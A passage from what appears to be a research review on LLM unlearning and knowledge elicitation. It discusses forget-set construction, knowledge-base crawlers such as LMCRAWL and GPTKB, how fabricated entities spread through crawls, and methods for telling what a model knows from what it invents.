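| Full CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| Taught pairs | – | – | – | 0.303 | 0.331 |

The shares for the RWKU-style set and CONFS are slightly lower than the 74% and 57% that their precision figures imply. Some facts in the first column may also be correct fragments that strict matching rejected, such as "Dhaka" for Majumdar.

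In the diagnostic measurements, sets with a larger share of unstored facts had more gradient overlap and did more damage to the model. The main experiment fits this pattern less well. The RWKU-style set did more damage than plain free recall, but the taught pairs did the most. They contain no unstored facts, so unstored facts can't be the main source of damage in that case.

Similarity between the forget set and the retained facts is a likely alternative explanation. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representation deteriorate most. GPT-4 wrote all the TOFU pairs in the same style, so training against full sentences about one author could easily affect similar sentences about another. CONFS pairs have short answers, which may protect the other authors whether or not the model has stored the facts. The sets also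 range in size from 300 to 4,000 pairs, which could change the amount of training.

The controlled split is therefore better evidence, because its taught and untaught facts share a source and style. It supports the claim that unstored facts do harm, but the main experiment suggests that other features of a forget set can matter at least as much.

Including fewer unstored facts in a set also doesn't make up for missing taught ones. For all three constructed sets, the researchers estimated how much forgetting would spread to the taught facts the set had missed, and found close to none beyond the general damage.

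### False pairs and unstored pairs

Li and colleagues found that the share of false pairs in a MAGE forget set hardly affects unlearning. This seems to conflict with the result of the controlled split, but their experiment varied whether the pairs were true and didn't measure whether the model had stored them. In the controlled split, all 15 facts per author are correct according to TOFU, and the only difference is whether the model had stored them.

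Even if every pair in a forget set is false, the model could still have stored most of them, as with Solvane's wrong birth year. MAGE makes this more likely because it builds its pairs from items that the model mentions repeatedly. If most of the pairs are stored, Kim and colleagues' account would predict little extra damage.

There is also some evidence that steady errors are specific to particular models. Tan and colleagues took questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same steady error on only 9.6% of them. One would expect more overlap if such errors were mostly guesses invited by the wording of the question. The low figure fits better with something the individual model picked up in training, although a larger model will also answer more questions correctly, which reduces the overlap.

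Wang and colleagues' experiments with damaged forget sets fit this account too, because the damage changed the wording of the material without replacing it with claims the model had never learned. Watermarked text, in which a language model's word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern, also worked about as well as the original.

Still, the distinction between truth and storage probably explains only part of the conflict, because a model is more likely to have stored a true claim about a celebrity than a false one. Suppose it has stored 90% of the correct pairs and 50% of the incorrect ones. Switching from an entirely correct set to an entirely incorrect one would then raise the share of unstored facts from 10% to 50%. If Kim and colleagues are right, this should visibly damage neighbouring knowledge, but Li and colleagues saw only marginal changes.

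Differences in the training could have hidden the damage. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, while Kim and colleagues adjusted every parameter in their main TOFU and RWKU experiments. True and false MAGE pairs may also share an answer, the person's name. Gradient ascent with MAGE lowered the score on neighbouring facts by only about five points out of 100, so it would be hard to see whether one mix of pairs did more damage than another.

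Kim and colleagues' results for famous people also support this. They used gradient ascent on ten people from RWKU, one at a time, with either the RWKU-style set or CONFS. The score on plain questions fell from 0.521 to 0.065 with the RWKU-style set and to 0.060 with CONFS. The scores on neighbouring facts were also close, at 0.347 and 0.354 respectively. Either the two sets contain similar shares of stored facts for celebrities, or the share matters less for them than for TOFU authors.

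A fairly easy test would be to add the person's name to every question in the pairs that GPT-4 labelled for Li and colleagues, then have the model answer each question many times. If the model gives the false answers about as consistently as the true ones, the original experiment hardly varied whether the model had stored the answer, and the two findings are compatible. If the false answers are much less stable, the flat result needs another explanation.

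A more decisive experiment would vary truth and storage independently. Researchers could choose obscure towns about which a model gives no consistent answers, write true and false claims about each, and train the model on half of the true claims and half of the false ones. That would give four forget sets (true and taught, false and taught, true and untaught, false and untaught), which should match in size, style and answer length. The researchers would then make the model unlearn each set for the same number of steps, once with LoRA and once by updating all parameters, and test what it still knows about other towns. If the damage depends on storage, each untaught set should do more damage than either taught set, and the truth of the claims should make little difference.

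## Crawling facts outward from a single starting name

CONFS goes only one question beyond the model's original claims, and MAGE stays within two or three steps of the person it starts from. A crawler goes much further because it also questions the model about every new name that appears in an answer, so one starting name can eventually lead to millions of others. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built the first crawler that needs only a starting name, described in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. They wanted a readable map of a model's knowledge, not a forget set, so they judged the results by whether the facts were true.

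### Relations as questions and objects as answers

Cohen and colleagues call their crawler LMCRAWL. It breaks the job into small tasks for the model, which was OpenAI's text-davinci-002:

1. The model lists relations that suit the name. The examples in the prompt pair the painter René Magritte with "place of birth", "spouse" and "field of work", and a town with "population" and "elevation above sea level". Each relation serves as a question.
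2. The model rewords each relation three times, following instructions such as "please describe 'field of work' in a few words".
3. The model gives other names for the subject, so that the crawler can ask about the same entity in several ways.
4. For each name and relation, the model gives one or more objects, or replies "Don't know".
5. The crawler keeps an object only if it comes up under at least two wordings.

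In a simpler version of the fourth prompt, every example has an answer. One asks for the mother of Kristin von der Goltz and gives "Kirsti Hjort". In the full version, five of the ten examples, including the one about von der Goltz, end in "Don't know", so the examples show the model that it may decline a question even when an answer exists.

The relation prompt's examples include "given name" and "family name", whose values the model can copy from the entity's name. The crawler could therefore report (Ingrid Solvane, family name, Solvane) as a correct fact even if the model had stored nothing about her.

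Cohen and colleagues tested the parts on 20 entities and confirmed the facts with Google searches and some manual checks. In the table, "facts" is the average number of confirmed facts per starting name. After one step, the crawler has asked only about the starting name, and after two, it has also asked about the names in the first answers.

| Version | One step: precision | One step: facts | Two steps: precision | Two steps: facts |
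|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, three sampled answers | 64.9% | 22.2 | 40.0% | 224.0 |
| Basic, greedy answers | 77.5% | 12.5 | 55.9% | 87.8 |
| Greedy, with "Don't know" | 82.9% | 10.2 | 72.4% | 45.8 |
| The same, with reworded relations | 80.9% | 12.7 | – | – |
| The same, with reworded subjects | 80.6% | 12.2 | – | – |
| Full LMCRAWL | 88.3% | 13.0 | 86.4% | 69.8 |

Letting the model answer "Don't know" raises precision, especially after two steps, where it also halves the number of confirmed facts. Rewording the questions recovers many of the lost facts, since the model may answer "Don't know" to one wording but give an answer to another. Each kind of rewording lowered precision by about two points when used alone, which is within the noise for 20 entities. Using them together raised precision, perhaps because the model seldom repeats a wrong answer when the wording changes.

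They then compared the basic greedy version with the full crawler on larger sets of new names:

| Starting names | Steps | Basic: precision | Basic: facts | LMCRAWL: precision | LMCRAWL: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of many kinds | 1 | 54.6% | 6.2 | 83.3% | 5.4 |
| 100 of many kinds | 2 | 43.4% | 26.1 | 82.0% | 21.4 |
| 20 well-known | 1 | 80.3% | 14.4 | 91.5% | 11.0 |
| 20 well-known | 2 | 62.1% | 82.3 | 90.9% | 61.2 |

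By these averages, the basic version produced about 34 unconfirmed facts per name for the 100 mixed names after two steps, and LMCRAWL produced about five. LMCRAWL therefore removed most of the errors and lost only about five correct facts per name.

In a manual check, 4.1% of the facts the searches had confirmed were wrong, and 22% of those they had rejected were true. Cohen and colleagues conclude that true precision is probably higher than they report. However, correcting for both kinds of mistake raises LMCRAWL's two-step figure only from 82% to about 83%. The basic version's figure would rise from 43% to as much as 54%, so the difference between the two versions is probably smaller than the searches suggested.

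### From a few dozen facts to 100 million

LMCRAWL needs several calls to the model for every relation, which makes a large crawl expensive. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead use one prompt per entity. Their database, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini, all reached from one starting entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush.

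The crawler prompts the model to list every fact it has stored about the subject as triples, or to return an empty list if it has none. The model then sorts the objects into named entities and everything else, such as dates and long phrases. Without this step, early crawls ended up collecting translations and facts about words. The crawler adds new names to a queue and works through it in layers, first taking all the names one step from Bush, then all those two steps away. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

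The prompt also includes a guideline of 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Hu and colleagues added this because the model otherwise gave similar numbers of facts for famous and obscure subjects. But about 860,000 of the 2.9 million entities got ten triples, one of the numbers in the prompt. A model that produces ten facts about a subject when it has stored only four has to invent the rest.

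The crawler asks about each entity only once, so it probably misses many facts. When the researchers repeated the query about Bush 100 times, 52 of the runs returned about 21 triples each. Together, those runs produced 79 distinct triples, although some were the same fact in different words.

Two later versions used newer models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran much the same procedure on GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) redesigned how the crawler identifies entities. Automatic judges produced the accuracy figures below by comparing samples with web search results.

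| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True triples | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible triples | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
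| Implausible or false triples | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable entities | 17% | 11.3% | 1.0% |

### Telling namesakes apart

The first two versions identify an entity only by its name. If the model uses several names for one thing, the database gets several entries, and if different things have the same name, they share one entry. The first version has five entries for the river Elbe, which give different lengths (1,094 or 1,091 kilometres). It merges duplicates only for people, and only if two entries have the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

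A crawler that identifies entities by name combines facts about different things that share a name into one entry. For example, *Munich* is both a city and a 2005 film. The same would happen to a private person who shares a name with a celebrity, and anyone using the combined entry as a forget set would be trying to delete facts about both people.

Version 2.0 gives each entity a number and a one-sentence description. When a name appears in a triple, the crawler finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini compares their descriptions with the triple to determine whether the name refers to one of them. If there is no match, GPT-5.1 writes a description, and GPT-5-mini then checks for a match among entries with exactly the same name. This second comparison helps with very common names, such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entries share.

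If the crawler processed "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment, neither would have an entry yet, so both would get one. To prevent this, it groups similar names, processes the earliest and makes each of the others wait, unless it has already checked that name more than 50 times.

Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand. The crawler was right 98 times when it linked a name to an entry with the same name, and 91 times when the names differed. All 100 pairs of namesakes it had kept apart were different things, and 95 of 100 entities had no duplicate among the 20 entries with the most similar names.

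One error involved Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. The model's answer was that he was influenced by his mother, Eleonora Gonzaga, but the crawler linked her to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later, so the next query would be about the empress.

### Why version 2.0 looks so much more accurate

The improvement from the first version to version 1.5 is probably due mainly to the model. In the 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues also ran their procedure on two other models and compared about 20,000 entities from each. Web sources confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Version 1.5, at 75.5%, is in line with the stronger models.

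The improvement in version 2.0 is harder to explain, because the judging changed as well. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that the share of true triples falls from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judge doesn't see the subject's description. The 80.0% matches the average of three judges in the longer paper, whose results differ considerably:

| Version and judge | Sees a description | True | Plausible | False |
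|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, human (200 triples) | Yes | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 2.0, automatic, writes its own searches | Yes | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes its own searches | No | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7, writes its own searches | No | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| 2.0, Llama 4 Scout, fixed searches | No | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| 1.5, Llama 3.1 70B, fixed searches | No | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |

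The last two rows are nearly the same. With a Llama model and fixed searches, the share of true triples is only four points higher in version 2.0 than in version 1.5, and the share of false triples is the same. Judges that could write their own searches labeled most of the doubtful triples plausible instead.

Version 2.0 may still be better. Hiding the description puts it at a disadvantage, because a release year of 2005 is correct for *Munich* the film but makes no sense for the city. Human checkers also found more errors in version 1.5, where they judged 14 of 100 triples incorrect and 75 correct.

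But the description affects human judgments as well. When Hu and colleagues were choosing a model for version 2.0, they checked 200 triples without descriptions and found that 83.5% of GPT-5.1's were true. That is 8.5 points above the human figure for version 1.5, with a standard error of about five points, so more than half of the apparent 19.5-point gain may come from the extra context. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions can also mislead, because a model wrote them. If a description and a triple contain the same mistake, each makes the other more convincing.

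The real gain could come from GPT-5.1, from putting the description in the prompt that asks for facts, or from a smaller crawl. Version 2.0 queried the model about roughly a million entities. Of its entries, 63% are in Wikidata, a large volunteer-edited database, compared with 43% for version 1.5, so version 2.0 may contain fewer obscure subjects. Running the old procedure on GPT-5.1 for the same number of entities, with the same human judges, would show how much the redesign contributed, but nobody has reported this test.

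Precision alone is also a poor guide for choosing a model. In the same 200-triple test, the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 86.5%, slightly better than GPT-5.1. But it typically gave only eight triples per entity, while GPT-5.1 gave 47, so GPT-5.1 produced more than five times as many true triples.

### The audit of version 1.5

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (October 2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors of version 1.5. One test used relations that should hold in both directions, such as spouse and sibling. Only 16% of the spouse triples and 23% of the sibling triples had a matching triple in the other direction.

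To check whether the crawler had simply missed the reverse triples, the researchers chose 100 one-way spouse triples and asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing direction. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave nothing in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction, so a model might give Solvane's name when asked about her husband but not his name when asked about her. An inventory built from questions that start from her name would then miss the marriage, while a crawl that reaches her husband could find it.

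The audit also found over 4,000 family triples in which one relative is fictional and the other is real. In the musical *Hamilton*, for example, the character Alexander Hamilton is married to the character Eliza Hamilton. When the crawler later asked about Eliza, the query contained only her name, so the model described the better-known historical woman. Version 2.0 could avoid this by including a description in the query, provided that it describes the character.

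Ghosh and colleagues checked the accuracy of 100 triples from each layer of the crawl. The share of entities listed in Wikidata fell in the deeper layers, but the share of true triples stayed about the same. Samples this small could miss a drop of several points between the first and last layers, but accuracy did not collapse, so GPT-4.1 seems to have a good deal of correct information about obscure subjects. The first version was less robust, and by its tenth layer the share of entities that a web search could verify had fallen to about 70%.

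Wrong claims about real things are a bigger problem in version 1.5 than invented subjects. The researchers collected 50 triples that they could not confirm by hand. In 32 of them, the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. For example, the model said William McKinley represented Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of its 17th. Another nine had a subject that was invented, ambiguous or very obscure. The remaining nine had a relation that made little sense, probably because the clean-up had merged it with a different one.

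The number of invented subjects is still hard to estimate. If 11.3% of the entities are unverifiable, that is about 690,000 entries, but some will be real things with little presence on the web. An invented person with a common name could also easily pass the automatic check, because it searched only for the entity's name and would find pages about real people.

### How one invented name leads to others

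Fabrications are especially harmful in a crawl because the crawler asks further questions about them. Suppose a model has stored nothing about Ingrid Solvane's marriage but produces the triple (Ingrid Solvane, spouse, Henrik Aasen), and Henrik Aasen does not exist. The next step checks only whether "Henrik Aasen" is a name, so the crawler adds it to the queue of names to ask about.

In version 2.0, Henrik Aasen also gets a description. The prompt tells the model to infer what it can from the triple and describe what is best known about him, with no option to say that he is unknown. The model might write "Henrik Aasen is a Norwegian publisher". The next prompt presents this description as background and asks for facts about him. The model can still return an empty list, but it now has enough material to invent more. It might give him a birthplace, Bergen, and a company, Havlys Press. Bergen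 is real and already has an entry, but Havlys Press is new, so the crawler asks the model who founded it.

Whether this dies out depends on $m$, the average number of new invented names that each invented entity adds. After $k$ more layers, one fabrication has produced on average

$$1+m+m^2+\dots+m^k$$

invented entities, including itself. Suppose each set of facts about an invented entity contains two new invented names. If the model provides facts 40% of the time and returns an empty list otherwise, $m$ is 0.8 and the total never exceeds five. If it provides them 60% of the time, $m$ is 1.2 and the total reaches about 32 after ten layers and keeps growing.

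Letting the model return an empty list can be an effective way to limit the crawl. In the first version of GPTKB, the model returned one for half of the 5.8 million names it received. However, that version also contains made-up series such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", or "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", where each name leads to the next. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for missing spouses, GPT-4.1 seldom left the answer empty.

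The effect differs greatly between models. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, limited the crawl to a narrow topic and waited to see whether the queue would empty. These are their average results for ancient Babylon, starting from King Hammurabi:

| Model | Runs that finished | Time | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 |
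| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | Stopped after 96 hours | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | Stopped after 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | Stopped after 96 hours | 5,199 |

Most of the extra triples from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were fabrications. Llama 4 Scout listed invented Wikidata identifiers as entities, and Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, which created a new entity each time. Llama 4 Scout's crawl also grew by straying to Iraq's central bank, which is real but was founded in 1947. GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish in Italian, German and French, mainly because it kept rephrasing existing names, such as turning "Elam's government" into "Elam's government during the Babylonian period".

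None of the three GPTKB crawls emptied its queue. The researchers stopped the first two after ten layers, and version 2.0 ended with roughly 600,000 entities still unqueried. Giordano and Razniewski estimate from the Babylon runs that a crawl exhausts a subject within about 20 layers of reaching it. By that estimate, we can't assume that a ten-layer crawl exhausted any subject, even those closest to Vannevar Bush.

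The crawler can miss entities even when it empties its queue. When GPT-4.1-mini completed the Babylon crawl repeatedly with the same settings, two runs shared on average only a third of their combined entity names. The overlap was greater for popular entities and smaller for those missing from Wikidata. The crawler asks only about names that have already come up, so one missing link early on is often enough to keep it from finding an entity.

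Giordano and Razniewski therefore suggest combining runs, and their final Babylon database keeps only the triples that appear in at least three of the ten runs. Like MAGE's threshold, this rule drops facts that rarely appear in the model's output. For example, it discards seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, because they appeared only in the first and fifth runs.

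## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it invents

Comparing repeated runs removes inventions only if they change from run to run. Models often invent an answer when they have stored nothing, even though the prompts in CONFS, MAGE and GPTKB let them answer "UNKNOWN" or return an empty list.

### Questions that assume an answer

The question "Which award did Ingrid Solvane win?" assumes that she won one. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested models on questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026). Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. They were only slightly more accurate than models without reasoning, and more strongly worded assumptions still influenced their answers.

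The model could check the assumption first. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) includes prompts that have a model list a question's assumptions and label each one true or false, but in that study weak checking of this kind made answers to general questions worse. In Solvane's case, checking would also just replace "Which award did she win?" with "Did she win an award?", and a model that has stored nothing about her prizes can only guess the answer to either question.

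A model can also fabricate an answer to a sound question, such as one about a person's birthday, which everyone has. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for one person's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The instruction alone did not stop the model from guessing, but a consistency filter would probably drop the answer because the dates contradict each other.

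### Familiar names and missing facts

Models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features (patterns of internal activity) that push the model towards declining to answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for well-known names suppress them. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it declined to answer when the researchers asked which sport he plays. When they activated the features for known names, it named a sport seemingly at random.

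The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher. The features for known names were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to name a paper by him as well. A model may therefore fabricate more about a person it has partial information about than about one it has never encountered.

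Researchers have found similar signals in open-weight models. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's internal activity at the last token of known names, such as Harry Potter, and unknown ones, such as TOFU's invented Jaime Vasquez. It picks out the features that best separate the two groups and uses them for unlearning.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports candidate "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one entity, in the early layers of seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the activity of one entity's neuron made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but barely affected others, and activating a single neuron was often enough to make the model recall facts about its entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models.

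Both methods read the signal at the end of the name. This signal may show that a model recognises Ingrid Solvane, but not that it has stored her mother's job.

A model can also replace a rare name with a more famous one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt described a man named Elon Ganor, but by the final layer the model's associations centred on Elon Musk, and it was far more likely to name Musk. A model questioning itself about a private person could similarly answer with facts about a celebrity.

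A model sometimes answers from a familiar association even though it has stored the right fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models which scientist each text described. Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. For many of the wrong answers, the model gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it alone. This is a reason to prefer short questions about single facts, such as those in CONFS, to questions that describe a person at length.

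### A one-word test of familiarity

Before asking for facts, a procedure could ask the model whether it knows the entity. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, tested this on GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K3. They were making training questions for web-search agents and wanted subjects that a model would have to look up.

For their more expensive measure, the model first writes a factual brief of up to 150 words about an entity, without tools. The model is instructed to include only facts it is confident about, or to state that it has no information. The same model then gets web search, extracts up to eight claims from the brief and labels each one true, false or unknown. The score is the share of claims labelled true, or zero if the model wrote no brief.

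The quick measure is to ask the model once whether it has enough specific knowledge to answer detailed questions about the entity. It must reply YES or NO, and the prompt ends with "If in doubt, answer NO." For GLM-5.1, this took about 5 seconds per entity, compared with 108 seconds for the brief and its checks.

The table compares the two measures on just under 300 entities per model. "Little-known" means the brief scored below 25%, and "well-known" means it scored at least 75%. The last row follows from the other published figures.

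| | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known entities that got a NO | 96.6% | 97.1% | 94.7% |
| Well-known entities that got a YES | 71.7% | 81.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of NO answers that concerned well-known entities | 29.2% | 14.7% | 43.3% |
| Share of YES answers that concerned little-known entities | 2% | 2% | 3% |

A YES was a good sign that the model could write a mostly verifiable brief, but a NO was much less informative, especially from Kimi-K3, which answered NO for many entities it could describe well. The instruction to answer NO when in doubt probably explains some of these answers.

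The figures for little-known entities may also overstate how well the test works. They include entities for which the model wrote no brief, and a model that has just declined to write about an entity will probably answer NO when asked whether it knows that entity. The harder case is a confident brief full of fabrications, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the one-word answer catches those.

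Even a perfect familiarity test would not separate the individual facts a model knows from those it invents. If a model writes eight claims about Solvane and the web confirms six, she scores 75% and counts as well-known. A YES about her would then cover all eight claims, including two that could be fabrications. A model that has stored only her birthplace and birth year should answer NO, and a procedure that stopped at that answer would miss both facts.

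The brief's claims are also checked against the web, so a false birth year that the model has stored for Solvane would lower her score, as would a true fact that appears nowhere online. Liu and colleagues therefore call both measures signals of the model's behaviour rather than of its true knowledge boundary.

The one-word question could still be useful in a crawler, which has to decide whether to ask about each new name. If each invented person leads to an average of 1.2 further invented names and the question stopped 95% of them, the average would fall to 0.06 and the chain would soon end. Liu and colleagues took their entities from web pages and didn't test invented ones. However, *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave very similarly on concepts that don't exist and on rare real ones, which gives some reason to expect the question to work on invented names too.

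The answers also vary by model. On a shared list of 5,995 entities, each pair of the three models agreed 84% to 90% of the time. One model's list of familiar names is therefore a fair guide to another's, but it doesn't replace asking the other model directly.

### Having a model grade its answers

To sort individual facts, a procedure has to ask about each answer, as DirectQA does with its yes-or-no checks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured how well this works on five small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question with the option to which it gave the highest average log-probability per token. The model then saw the question and that answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.

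One set of questions came from ARC-Challenge, a collection of difficult school science questions, and the other from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. "Likelihood" is the confidence taken directly from the option scores, with no second question.

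| Model | ARC: likelihood | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: likelihood | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |

Self-checking helped three of the models a great deal on science questions. Keeping only the half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the highest confidence cut its error rate from 40% to 12%. On TruthfulQA, the same rule cut it only from 47% to 35%. TinyLlama's self-check usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones on that benchmark.

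One would expect this pattern if a check can catch a slip but not a misconception the model has stored. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The wording of the check also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on the science questions, where changing it never moved any model's score by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, presenting the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620, which moved it from below the likelihood score to just above it.

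The total log-probability of an answer, a simpler measure than the self-check, was often as good and needs no second question. Using it instead of the average per token gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.742 on TruthfulQA, well above the model's self-check. On the science questions, the self-check did better for the same model, with an AUROC of 0.886 compared with 0.753 for total log-probability.

These results may overstate how well the self-check would filter answers in self-questioning. The answers tested here came from a crude scoring rule, and the model may not have chosen them with a different prompt, so the check had more obvious mistakes to find. In self-questioning, the model judges an answer it has just written, so the question and the check are more likely to share a mistake.

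Asking a model to state its confidence can be even less informative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on Apple devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Sampling five answers and comparing them was the only approach that worked well on both factual and reasoning questions. On factual questions, its AUROC was 0.194 higher than that of a score combining stated confidence with signs of hedging. This favours the kind of filter that CONFS uses over asking the model how confident it is, although the experiment again measured whether answers were true, not whether the model had stored them.

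### Training a model to check its facts

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do this checking as part of answering. Their method, VeriFY, builds worked examples from TriviaQA. In each example:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a second question that tests the answer from another angle, for example by rewording the original or asking about something the answer implies.
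3. The first model answers the second question without seeing its original answer.
4. It then answers the original question again, this time with the second question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the old and new answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with a refusal.

The researchers then trained the first model on these examples. Some examples contain wrong answers, which ordinary training would teach the model to repeat. To avoid this, one version of the method includes the wrong parts as context but doesn't train the model to produce them.

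The next table shows the percentages of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly, in that order. Each model declined the rest. "Refusal training" teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, and "resampling" leaves the model unchanged but withholds an answer if several samples disagree.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Resampling | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
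| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 62.4 / 6.4 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 72.0 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 |

VeriFY removes many wrong answers and keeps most of the correct ones, which is the best balance for a general assistant. A different balance might be better for building a forget set. On Llama-3.1-8B, resampling left only 2.1% of questions with a wrong answer, compared with 10.1% for VeriFY, but it also lost far more correct answers. That loss could be acceptable if fabrications in the forget set do a lot of damage.

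The skill transferred only partly to other material. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were correct rose from 44% to 56%. The training examples also did not transfer between model families. After training on Gemma-2-9B's examples, Qwen2.5-7B declined only 0.3% of questions, and 69% of its answers were correct, compared with 68% before training. Training on its own examples raised that share to 86%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently.

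The selection of examples limits what the training can achieve. The training set includes an example only if the first answer was correct and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. This excludes every case where the model gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it. The training therefore includes no examples of the most persistent errors, and this may help explain why between 30% and 68% of the original wrong answers in the table remain.

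### Wrong answers that never change

If a model gives the same false answer to every version of a question, and confirms it whenever asked, no check that relies on its answers can expose the error. How common such errors are depends on how strictly researchers define them.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) started with factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly. They reworded each question and varied the instructions and sampling settings to see whether any version produced the right answer. For about 62% of the errors, at least one version did. For another 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, because in most of the other cases the model now expressed doubt at least once.

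Letting the model decline to answer is therefore very effective in this setting, but the remaining errors are hard to catch. Seven existing uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of them on average, although results varied widely between methods.

The 4% could be higher than the share of errors that would pass a consistency filter, because the category includes answers that are wrong in a different way each time, which a filter would drop. It could also be far too low, because a single correct answer is enough to remove an error from the category. Among questions that the models first got wrong but later got right at least once, the typical question was answered correctly in only four or five of 30 rewordings. If most of the other answers repeat the same mistake, that mistake will usually pass the filter.

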